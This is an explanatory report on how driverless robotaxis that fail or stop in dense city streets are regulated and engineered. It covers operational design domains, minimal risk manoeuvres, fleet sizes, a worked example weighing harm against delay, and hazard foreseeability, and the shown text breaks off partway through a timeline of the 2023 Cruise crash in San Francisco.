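# Rules and contingency plans for driverless cars that fail in dense cities

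## How driverless cars reach city streets

In a driverless car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, and nobody sits in the driver's seat. Companies in the United States and China run thousands of these cars as taxis ("robotaxis"), and most rides are uneventful. Occasionally a car has to stop because it meets something it cannot handle or because a part breaks.

Suppose a robotaxi carrying a passenger stops halfway down a street on a weekday evening. Parked cars line both sides, leaving only one lane, and a fire engine on its way to a kitchen fire has just turned in behind it. A human driver would mount the pavement, pull out into the junction ahead, or at least hear the shouting, but the robotaxi's front seat is empty.

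The scene is invented, but a similar incident happened in Dallas. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable had to manually drive an empty robotaxi out of the way because it was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi service in the US.

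### One ride, from booking to breakdown

The terms that engineers and regulators use for such failures are easiest to learn from the ride that led up to the stop.

The passenger booked the car from a hotel. The app accepted the trip because the hotel, her destination and the roads between them were all inside the car's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and times for which the company designed the system. If she had asked to go to a cabin in the mountains, the app would not have offered her a ride. Because the ODD also includes weather, thick fog can put a car outside it even while the car is stopped at a red light.

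On the way, the car carried out the dynamic driving task (or "driving task"), which means steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road from moment to moment. The passenger chose the destination, which is not part of the task. The hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within the ODD make up the automated driving system (ADS), and while it is active the car needs no human driver. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, applies the term more loosely to systems that do "part or all" of the driving task. The narrower meaning is more useful for discussing failures, because a system that does only part of the driving leaves a person to do the rest, and that person can also deal with the breakdown.

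SAE International, the engineering society that sets the standard terms, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives with help. At level 3 the system drives, but someone in the driver's seat has to take over when it signals. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters most for failures, because from level 4 up nobody in the car ever has to take over. A level 4 car works only under limited conditions, while a level 5 car would work everywhere. Most commercial services run at level 4, according to Buckley and colleagues. When a prototype with a test driver aboard fails, it belongs with the cars that have a human to fall back on, whatever level its makers are aiming for.

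Ten minutes into the ride, the car reached roadworks that had closed its lane, where a workman was waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. The car stopped and sent its camera pictures to an operations centre, where an employee confirmed that it could go round. This is called remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or authorise the car while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to steer. If the employee had steered from her desk, that would have been remote driving, which has different risks because any network delay also delays the driver's braking.

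This kind of help is routine. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 remote assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about one stop every 206 miles, or four for every hundred rides. The service therefore depends on a working data link and on someone being free to answer.

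The car in the narrow street had a different kind of problem. Suppose the laser sensor on its roof failed and the ADS could no longer drive normally. Whatever the system or a person does next is called the fallback. In a level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat provides it. In a robotaxi, the system has to provide it, and it tries to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. A car stopped with its hazard lights on, in a street where nobody drives fast, fits that description well enough, even if it is blocking a fire engine.

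If the car then cannot continue and somebody has to fetch it or drive it away, California's regulations class the stop as an immobilisation, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The definition covers only stops in an active traffic lane on a public road, so it excludes a car that breaks down in a parking bay.

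### Who lets the car on to the road

There are three main legal routes to the street, and a robotaxi in San Francisco has to take two of them at once.

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a model. A national authority uses tests and the maker's own safety documents to assess the car and, for automated driving, how the maker manages safety. It then issues a certificate for the type, which allows the maker to sell every car it builds to that type. Individual countries decide where the car may carry passengers. Germany, for instance, requires separate official approval of the area where driverless cars will run, so an official there must consider the streets.

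American federal law has no such step before sale. This route also assesses the car, but the maker certifies that it meets the federal safety standards, which cover design and equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls, and it can act late. Robotaxis had been carrying the public for years by July 2026, when NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (police, fire and ambulance crews) and demanded a solution from the makers, as Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*.

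California also requires permits, which it issues to the operator. A company first gets a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a driver aboard, then one to test without a driver, then one to deploy. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies that held the first permit in June 2026 and only six that had ever received the second. Since April 2026, an ordinary-sized car must cover 50,000 miles with a test driver before its maker can move to the next permit. At the mileage Hubbard gives, Waymo's California fleet covers that distance in three to four hours. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may run a commercial passenger service.

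In California, a company must tell the DMV its operational design domain (ODD). Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can shrink that ODD, or cut the number of cars in a particular area, if something goes wrong. The city has much less power, although it owns the kerbs and sends out the fire engines. In January 2023, when San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted to keep Waymo from offering commercial rides throughout the city, it could only write to the state commission and ask it to refuse. In July 2026, a city supervisor was pressing for a local law to fine companies whose cars impede an emergency response, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

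Responsibility for road vehicles in the United States is divided on the assumption that the car and the driver are separate, which is part of the difficulty. According to Buckley and colleagues, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicle design, the states handle licensing, and states and cities deal with what happens on the road. In a robotaxi, the vehicle's own equipment does the driving, so whether it pulls over for a siren is a question of both vehicle design and driving competence. An agency responsible for either one can reasonably assume that the question belongs to another agency.

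China also requires official authorisation for robotaxis, which it can stop granting. After incidents with Baidu's cars in Wuhan, the authorities suspended authorisations for several months and resumed them in July 2026, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

### What a dense city does to a stopped car

The failed roof sensor would have mattered little on a wide suburban avenue, because the car would have rolled to the kerb and the fire engine could have driven past.

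In city centres, parked cars, delivery vans and bus stops take up the kerb, so a failing car seldom has a free space within reach. If it stops on a single-lane street, it blocks the street. A bus can sometimes get around a stopped car, but a tram cannot leave its rails, so a car on the track holds up the trams behind it. Pedestrians are a metre or two away and cross between stationary vehicles, so even moving slowly to clear the lane is riskier than staying put. Fire engines and ambulances pass often because so many people live and work nearby.

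A January 2023 letter from the San Francisco authority, quoted by the California State Assembly, provides some evidence that these are the places where cars get stuck. The authority used emergency calls and other reports to describe unplanned stops that blocked traffic lanes for minutes to hours. The reported failures clustered on downtown streets, at intersections, on streets with public transport or cycle routes, and on the 12% of the city's streets that account for more than 68% of its severe and fatal injury crashes.

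These reports came from the public and are not a full count. Busy streets have more witnesses, and robotaxis probably spend more of their time there, so reports would cluster there to some extent even if cars failed equally often everywhere. The authority thought it was seeing only a fraction of the stops, because most reports came from late at night, when few people are around to notice. The April 2026 rules should produce better figures, because they require operators to report every immobilisation, how many minutes it lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. Before then, the DMV learned of such stops from social media and the news.

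In a city, a company's robotaxis also gather where the riders are. Because they run similar software, many can get stuck at once, whereas human drivers mostly break down one at a time and for unrelated reasons. Robotaxis can fill the roads even when no part of them is faulty. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park at the northern edge of San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

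### How many cars there are

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It was then operating in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The company says little about how it distributes its cars among cities, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relayed rough estimates from Bloomberg at the start of September. Dividing those estimates by area gives an even rougher measure of how densely the cars are distributed.

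| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Service area (sq km) | Cars per sq km (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | 0.8 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 | 0.8 |

The low averages of one or two cars per square kilometre include a lot of suburb (the city of San Francisco covers only about 120 of the 860 square kilometres). They are a poor guide to how many cars are on any particular street on an evening like 4 July.

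Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, according to data that Hubbard analysed. In the third quarter, its cars drove 47.9% of their miles there without a rider, so a fire crew that comes up behind a stopped robotaxi may find it empty, as in Dallas. The cars needed remote assistance at the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter. If that rate holds, a fleet five times as large will need about five times as much help.

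The Chinese fleets are roughly similar in size, though exact numbers are harder to establish. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, according to *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), by the Chinese business desk 红星资本局. Both totals include cars abroad. In Guangzhou, Pony.ai's service area now covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, including much of the city centre.

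The published figures for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, cover rides and distances. Baidu counted 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak of over 300,000 in a week, not far below Waymo's recent rate in California. In August, Baidu (2026) published results for the second quarter of 2026, but their operating highlights included neither the number of rides nor the number of cars. According to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, a report on the company's results, Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. That is about 21 million miles, compared with Waymo's 33.3 million in one American state.

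Wuhan was Apollo Go's largest driverless zone in China, at 3,000 square kilometres, until the service there shut down on 1 April 2026. The day before, a system failure had left many of its cars standing in the road. The service resumed in August. Industry observers cited by the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily said it covered outer districts with simpler roads but not the crowded centre (*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026).

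## Minimal risk manoeuvres: how a car chooses where to stop

When Baidu's cars stood still in the roads of Wuhan, a passer-by could not have told whether a particular car had steered itself to that spot as a precaution or had broken down there. Engineers treat these as different events. The two kinds of stop rely on different equipment, and a car that stops as a precaution usually ends up in a better place.

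### The manoeuvre and the condition

A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving by which a failing car tries to reach its minimal risk condition (MRC). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for the manoeuvre, 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), defines it as a manoeuvre that the automated driving system (ADS) performs during the fallback to attain the MRC. The standard takes its definition of the MRC from J3016, SAE International's (2021) taxonomy, which also sets out the levels of automation. J3016 defines an MRC as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the ADS may bring the car to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The joint ISO/SAE edition of the taxonomy, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision, so the wording may change.

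In one J3016 example, a driverless car in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, drives to the road shoulder, parks and automatically calls for help. Few city-centre streets have a shoulder, so most real cases would be harder than this one.

The definition mentions only crashes, so a car that is blocking a fire engine can still meet it. The British standards body's glossary has a broader definition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives the purpose of the stop as reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", which plausibly includes the death of a patient in a delayed ambulance.

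Several other kinds of stop look the same as an MRM to a bystander. The most important is the failure mitigation strategy, which SAE defines as a function of the vehicle and expressly not of the ADS. It brings the car to a controlled stop in its current path after a failure so severe that the ADS can no longer control the car's motion, or after the driver of a level 3 car has ignored a request to take over for too long. During an MRM the ADS is still driving, though badly, and can compare places to stop, whereas a failure mitigation strategy cannot choose where the car stops.

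Emergency braking responds to an object in front of the car during normal driving, whereas an MRM responds to a problem with the car or its surroundings. According to ISO, the two run independently and in parallel, so a car on its way to the kerb should still brake for a cyclist. An MRM is also usually gentler, because it aims for the safest stop the car can achieve, and stopping quickly is secondary. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an early industry draft from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, says that a stop is neither an MRM nor failure mitigation if a passenger presses an emergency button because of a fire or a fight in the cabin.

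ISO also excludes temporary stops from its definition of an MRM, so a car that waits inside its operational design domain (ODD), still able to drive, has not begun one. This probably describes many of the remote assistance stops in California's figures, as well as the hypothetical stop at the roadworks. A temporary stop can block a fire engine just as an MRM can, but the distinction affects what the car can do next, because an ADS that has begun an MRM cannot automatically return to normal driving.

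### Why "minimal" does not mean acceptable

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", a definition taken from earlier work on fault tolerance. "Minimal" risk is only the lowest risk among the options open at the time, and it may still be unreasonable. If a car has lost its steering in the fast lane of a motorway, stopping there may be its least dangerous option, but it is still very dangerous.

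A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that if the MRC is whatever state an ADS can reach in its present condition, every ADS that can stop at all will always reach it. A cheaply built car would meet the level 4 requirement to achieve an MRC without human help even if it could only halt in its lane.

The essay proposes splitting the term MRC in two. The "attainable" MRC is the best state this car can reach given all its faults, including those in the ADS. The "expected" MRC is the best state a working ADS could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. The two are the same if the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, because no driver could get the car to the side. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be all it can manage, while a working system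 would have reached the shoulder. Under this split, the stop counts as a failure of the ADS, though that does not by itself show that the designers were negligent, since every system fails sometimes. A car without adequate backup power also has to meet the same expectation as a car with it.

A difficulty with the proposal, which the essay concedes, is that somebody has to decide where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, which applies the brakes on the computer's command, could belong to either.

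For an expected minimal risk condition, the essay requires at minimum a stop outside the active lane, unless the vehicle or the driving environment prevents it. On a dense city street with parked cars on both sides, the environment nearly always does. The operator of the robotaxi that lost its roof sensor in the single-lane street could therefore argue that the car stopped where it should have. But a working automated driving system could have driven another eighty metres and pulled out of the lane at the junction. Whether the stop counts as a failure depends on how far ahead one looks for a better place, and the definition does not specify that distance.

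### From fault to standstill

The sequence starts when the car detects that something is wrong. ISO leaves this step out of its standard, on the ground that too many things can start an MRM and the industry has no agreed way of classifying them. Two engineers have since attempted a classification. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for an MRM in three categories:

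- The car can no longer drive properly inside its ODD, for instance after a crash, a hardware fault, a software error, a power failure, a lost radio link or sudden ice.
- The car reaches or crosses the limits of its ODD.
- Something happens that the design did not take into account. This includes hazards that the designers foresaw but underestimated, and passengers who misbehave.

The list is not presented as complete, and its groups are not clearly separated. A sensor fault belongs to the first group and a lack of reliable sensor information to the second, though one will often cause the other. Still, the list shows that little of the problem is mechanical, since it includes fog banks, faded lane markings and other people's traffic offences.

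A car can only respond to trouble it detects. The Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre that ran a project on these stops in 2022, lists three situations in which a safety driver has to step in: when the car leaves its ODD, when a system fails, and when the ADS does the wrong thing. An automated stop can replace the driver in the first two situations but not in the third, because an ADS that has mistaken a closed lane for an open one does not detect a problem and so does not start an MRM.

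Once the ADS has detected the fault, it has to work out what the car can still do, which depends partly on its backup systems. Stopping in a straight line requires little more than working brakes, so a second, independent braking system keeps this simplest stop available if the first fails. It also lets the car slow at a chosen rate. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended that holding the car still afterwards should not depend on electrical power, so that a car with a dead battery does not roll downhill.

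Backup steering lets a car follow a bend while slowing down, and leave its lane. Without it, a car that brakes in a straight line on a curved street ends up across the oncoming lane or among the parked cars.

If the main power fails, the car needs backup power to keep driving until it can stop, because its computers, sensors and electric steering all run on electricity. Whether the reserve lasts long enough depends on the traffic as well as the battery, so one that is ample at midnight may be too small at rush hour. In stop-and-go traffic, the reserve can run out before the car finds a gap to reach the side of the road. The ADS then shuts down, leaving only the failure mitigation strategy.

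A car with a failed sensor relies on its backup sensors to check that the way to a better stopping place is clear. The car in the narrow street had lost its roof laser but might still have had cameras and radar. If they covered the road ahead, it could have followed its lane slowly to the corner. Pulling across a cycle lane to the kerb also requires a reliable view to the side and behind, so a car may be able to drive on safely even when it can't safely pull over.

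Installing two of the same part does not always protect a car, because one event can disable both. The 2019 industry draft gives the example of a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. Kröger and Brettin cite power stations, where adding identical emergency generators did not make failure rare enough, so operators needed generators of different designs. For a car, this suggests backing up a laser sensor with radar, which fails for different reasons, rather than with a second laser.

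Once the ADS has determined what the car can still do, it compares places to stop. ISO divides the options into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. The simplest is the straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering towards any particular place. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lines. A shoulder stop takes it out of the traffic. The car may switch between types during the manoeuvre if conditions change. The UN's rules call the end state a "mitigated risk condition", and draft guidance for them adds the option of leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

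Manufacturers largely decide how a car chooses among these manoeuvres. ISO sets out principles for the decision but no algorithm. A British guide, BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), goes somewhat further and recommends assessing the risks of the manoeuvre and the stopping place together, then selecting the pair with the lowest overall risk, given what triggered the stop. A harder manoeuvre can therefore be the better choice if it ends in a much safer position.

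The car then drives the path it has selected, perhaps in limp-home mode, with its speed or steering range restricted. It may briefly leave its ODD, and under ISO's standard it may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for example by stopping illegally. It has to signal its state to people inside and outside. Hazard lights are enough for the drivers behind, but they don't show a police officer whether the car is about to move again.

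ISO has published test procedures for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, both of which leave the car in traffic. The tests for a shoulder stop belong to a second part of the standard, which Kröger and Brettin describe as a draft. ISO defines a shoulder as a strip outside the lane where a car in trouble can get out of the traffic or an emergency vehicle can bypass congestion, and a city kerb full of delivery vans can't be used for either.

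### Stopping without looking

Brettin and Salem's group argue that not every controlled stop is a minimal risk manoeuvre. They say a car that brakes without analysing its surroundings may reach a minimal risk condition, but any other manoeuvre might too, and braking this way does nothing to minimise risk.

A robotaxi can avoid being hit from behind by checking for following traffic before it brakes. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h with another car one second, or about 14 metres, behind it. The driver behind takes a second and a half to react and travels 21 metres in that time. If the robotaxi brakes hard and the driver then brakes equally hard, the gap is 7 metres too short and the cars collide. If the robotaxi detects the car behind and brakes only a third as hard, a driver who brakes hard after the same delay loses only 3 or 4 metres of the gap. The gentler stop takes three times the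 distance, so the robotaxi also has to check that the road ahead is clear.

Several members of the group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the drivers behind reacted. They judged the straight-line stop unsafe, with a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a human would. They note that this result depends on their assumptions, and following distance is the obvious one to question. Brettin and colleagues also quote a British guide to remote operation that calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

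The criticism applies to braking as a reflex, which many people would assume is the safe default. It does not rule out ISO's straight stop, for which the standard includes detection requirements. A car can still monitor the road while braking in a straight line.

The group is mainly concerned about remote help. In the roadworks example, the robotaxi asked for help because the ADS could not manage alone. If the data link fails when the car is halfway through, on the wrong side of the road and facing oncoming traffic, the ADS has to perform an MRM in the same conditions it could not handle a minute earlier. J3016 offers little guidance, because it classes the loss of a remote driver's connection as failure mitigation, which is outside its scope.

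Brettin and colleagues propose that a company use remote driving or remote assistance only where the car can carry out an MRM by itself, without any connection. They would assign the MRM to a dedicated system, whereas ISO's standard treats it as a function within the ADS. A separate system could keep working when the ADS fails, and stopping safely is a smaller task than completing a trip. But the system would have to work in conditions that the designers left out of the ODD because they were hard. The proposal is based on reasoning and an illustrative use case, so it is unknown whether such a system could cope with a busy building site. The proposal does establish that an operator cannot treat remote help as a fallback for every failure, because remote help also needs a fallback.

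### Minutes in the road

The comparison of stopping places so far leaves out how long the car will be there. One can include it by adding up two kinds of harm:

*expected harm = harm during the manoeuvre + (harm per minute stopped × minutes stopped)*

In an invented example, with harm measured in arbitrary units, a robotaxi with a damaged sensor can either stop in its lane or pull over to the kerb. Stopping in the lane is easy and causes 1 unit of harm, plus 0.5 for every minute the car stands there, because other cars swerve round it and an emergency vehicle may come up behind. Pulling over in a street full of pedestrians and cyclists causes 5 units, but only 0.05 a minute once the car is at the kerb.

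| Minutes until the car is gone | Stop in lane | Limp to kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 5.45 |
| 30 | 16.0 | 6.5 |
| 120 | 61.0 | 11.0 |

Limping to the kerb adds 4 units at the start and saves 0.45 units for each minute the car waits there, so the options break even after 4 ÷ 0.45, or about 9 minutes. The car should stay where it is if someone will move it sooner than that, and limp to the kerb otherwise. The better stop therefore depends on how quickly the company will retrieve the car, which the car's sensors cannot measure.

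Stopping in the lane can be the better choice most of the time and still be worse on average. Suppose staff get the car moving within 4 minutes nine times out of ten, but take an hour and a half the tenth time. Stopping in the lane is better on the nine short delays. But the mean delay is 12.6 minutes, at which stopping in the lane is worse, at 7.3 units against about 5.6 for the kerb, so a car that cannot predict how long it will wait should limp to the kerb. Long delays are also most likely when many cars stop at once and too few operators are free, and a rule tuned on ordinary days would then choose wrongly for the whole fleet.

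The break-even point depends heavily on the street. Where the stopped car blocks the only lane, the harm might be 2 units a minute, and limping to the kerb is better if the stop would last more than two minutes. On an empty road at four in the morning, the harm might be 0.1 units a minute, and the break-even time is 80 minutes. If the fault has left the car nearly blind, so that limping to the kerb causes 20 units of harm, the break-even time rises from 9 minutes to 42. The last case is realistic, since in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over after a crash.

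Most stopped cars do little harm, but occasionally one delays help for someone in cardiac arrest. The harm per minute is therefore the chance that something serious happens in that minute, multiplied by how bad it would be. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a manufacturer that programs its cars to prefer one stop to another has made some assumption about them.

The sum covers a single stop, but a regulator has to judge a service whose cars stop repeatedly. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions (MRCs) to suit different degrees of damage. In Kröger and Brettin's summary of their view, whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often the cars perform the manoeuvre, how risky the position is, and how quickly the operator resolves it.

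Considering the three together can change how a service is judged. With the same invented figures, a fleet that stops in the lane ten times a day and clears each car in 5 minutes causes 35 units of harm. A fleet that stops there only once a day but takes an hour to clear the car causes 31. A rule based only on where the cars stop would treat the two fleets alike. Their totals are also close, but the first company needs better software and the second needs a recovery crew nearer the centre.

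### Getting out of the stopped state

Kröger and Brettin observe that most research on MRMs ends when the car comes to rest. Most of the rules end there too. In the European Union, a car may leave the MRC only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. The rules leave the detailed instructions to the manufacturer's manual. German law requires the remote operator to review the manoeuvres that the car proposes. Swiss law is stricter about physically moving a stuck car. If the ADS cannot move it, only a driver on the spot may do so. ISO requires human involvement whenever a car resumes driving after an MRC.

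All this suits a car that stopped for a cloudburst and can continue when the rain eases. Kröger and Brettin found nothing on partial faults, or on what to do when the fault remains and someone has to remove the car from the road. A car that has lost its backup power supply, for example, still drives well, but one more fault could cause an uncontrolled stop. The rules they examined do not specify whether it may take its passenger another two kilometres.

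To explore what operators would face, they drew "scenario trees" for five of their nearly 30 causes. Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches through yes-or-no questions to an end state. They built the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases, the car could start the MRM safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic under the remote operator's responsibility, sometimes with a partly defective ADS.

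The branches have no probabilities, so the trees cannot show how common any of these outcomes would be. A few experts can still show that a situation is possible and that the rules do not cover it, and anyone can check the second point by reading the rules.

The operator can leave the car where it is, have it drive slowly to a better place, or send it back into traffic. Moving it can be dangerous because the connection may drop halfway and leave the car somewhere worse, or the fault may make it swerve into the next lane. Other drivers, who have got used to steering round the car, may not expect it to move. The operator also has to understand the scene mainly through the failed car's sensors, possibly after hours in which nothing happened, and possibly while responsible for several other cars. Kröger and Brettin find this paradoxical because the industry built these systems to take human error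 out of driving but gave the hardest moments back to a human.

Their diagram compares the risk of staying and moving on highways and on urban or rural roads. The heights in it are illustrative, and they note that real values could put the options in a different order. They rate urban stops as less critical mainly because the traffic is slower. That reasoning concerns collisions, so it doesn't show that a stop in a city lane is fairly harmless. They also focus on privately owned cars, whereas a robotaxi company has many cars that may stop at once. They acknowledge that a shoulder might not have room for all of those cars.

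Their boldest suggestion is that a car should probably not drive on a stretch of road where the only available stop is unacceptable, even if it is able to drive there. The ODD would then cover only places where the car can drive and can also stop acceptably.

The proposed rule is aimed at places such as road tunnels. Suppose a tunnel is a kilometre long and has no shoulder or refuge bays. A car that stops inside has to stop in a traffic lane, in poor light, with fast vehicles coming round the bend and no easy way out for the passenger. Under the rule, the robotaxi would take the bridge instead. But after most faults, a car with enough redundancy could still drive out at 20 km/h in three minutes, so the tunnel exit would be an available stopping place. The rule would therefore favour manufacturers that can show their cars will nearly always get that far.

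The rule can only require that a car nearly always avoid a bad stop, because a broken axle stops any car where it is. If the mere possibility of a bad stop were enough to close a road, every tunnel would be closed to all vehicles, including those with human drivers. The rule therefore needs a limit on how often a bad stop may happen, which is the frequency in Gyllenhammar's test.

Single-lane streets are harder because a stopped car can block a fire engine. That makes the stop unacceptable, even though almost any stop there is tolerable by the usual measure of crash risk, since the car moves slowly and the passenger can step out on to the pavement. Applied strictly, the rule would keep robotaxis out of much of an old city centre and deny them to the people who live there, who may have the most use for a car that comes to the door. A human driver's car can also break down in the same street,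 but someone is there to push it.

The case for excluding driverless cars from a street depends on how long a stopped car would stay there. It is weak if the operator can reliably remove the car within two minutes and strong if removal takes forty, especially outside a fire station. This suggests setting the operational design domain (ODD) street by street and hour by hour, according to how fast the company can actually clear a car from each street. A company could then gain access to a narrow street by stationing a recovery driver nearby, but only for the hours when that driver was on duty.

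## Which worst cases a manufacturer can be asked to foresee

A company can promise to clear a street quickly only if it has thought about what might go wrong there, and no company can think of everything. The usual compromise is to hold a manufacturer to what it could reasonably have foreseen. People struggle to agree on what that covers, partly because they use "the worst case" to mean several different things and sometimes give an average when asked about it.

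### Worst cases, likely cases and averages

Suppose a fire service asks a robotaxi company how bad a stop in a narrow street could be. The company might answer with the average harm its cars do per mile. Waymo uses this kind of average when it compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. The average helps a city decide whether the cars do more good than harm overall, but one disastrous stop among millions of uneventful miles barely changes it.

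The company might instead describe the most likely failure, in which the car stops at unfamiliar roadworks, an employee responds within a minute, and the car drives on. A company that plans only for this will have enough staff for short stops but nobody to send when a car won't move.

The fire service wants to know about the worst reasonably foreseeable outcome, which here is a car stuck in the only lane with a fire engine behind it and people still inside a burning building. Fires and breakdowns are both common in a large city, so the two will probably happen together if a fleet operates for long enough.

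The worst conceivable outcome is much less likely. The car might stop over a leaking gas main and set off an explosion that destroys a hospital. People can imagine endless scenarios like this, and a rule that required protection against all of them would ban every vehicle.

### Known and unknown hazards

The main engineering standard on this subject is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies, where the system works as built but its specification or performance is not good enough. For example, a working camera may still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor or a software bug.

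The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the system. The examples here are invented.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A red light on a clear day | A pedestrian against a low sun |
| **Unknown** | A carnival float that the software happens to treat as a lorry | A combination nobody has thought of, in which the car hits someone |

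The developer's job is to make hazardous situations safe. If low sun blinds the camera, the developer can fit a better one or keep the car off that street at sunset. To fix an unknown hazard, the developer first has to find it through long road tests, simulation or deliberately exposing the system to difficult conditions. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from a standards body for vehicle testing, describes the goal as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unsafe ones is "sufficiently low". The developer therefore does not have to find every hazard, but it needs evidence that few remain. The standard also covers monitoring after release, when customers' journeys will reveal some of the remaining hazards.

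A developer can be at fault for a case it did not know about. Unknown cases are those the developer has not found, so a developer that hardly looks will have many of them. A case is "reasonably foreseeable" if a competent developer should have found it. ISO applies the phrase mainly to misuse, including misuse by other people on the road, but excludes deliberate abuse of the system. Developers are supposed to plan for predictable misuse, and one of ISO's examples is a driver who stops paying attention while a level 2 system is helping to drive.

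Kröger and Brettin include "foreseeable but unconsidered hazards" in their list of reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), and blame would usually arise from these. Another entry combines events beyond imagination with events that the designers excluded as extremely improbable. These should be separated when assigning blame, because designers who excluded an event had thought of it, so a regulator can ask to see how they worked out the probability.

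Whether an event was foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. Suppose a pedestrian crosses against the signal, gets stuck halfway, is struck by a car whose driver doesn't brake, tumbles over its roof and lands in front of a robotaxi. That sequence had quite possibly never happened anywhere before October 2023. But the same event can also be described as a person ending up underneath a car, which happens fairly often.

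### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The engineering firm Exponent analysed this crash for the robotaxi company Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the analysis's timelines into one and draws safety lessons, which were outside the scope of Exponent's work.

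At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, the robotaxi in the lane nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. Times in the table run from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 |
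| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and walks into the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops | 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead | 18.4 |
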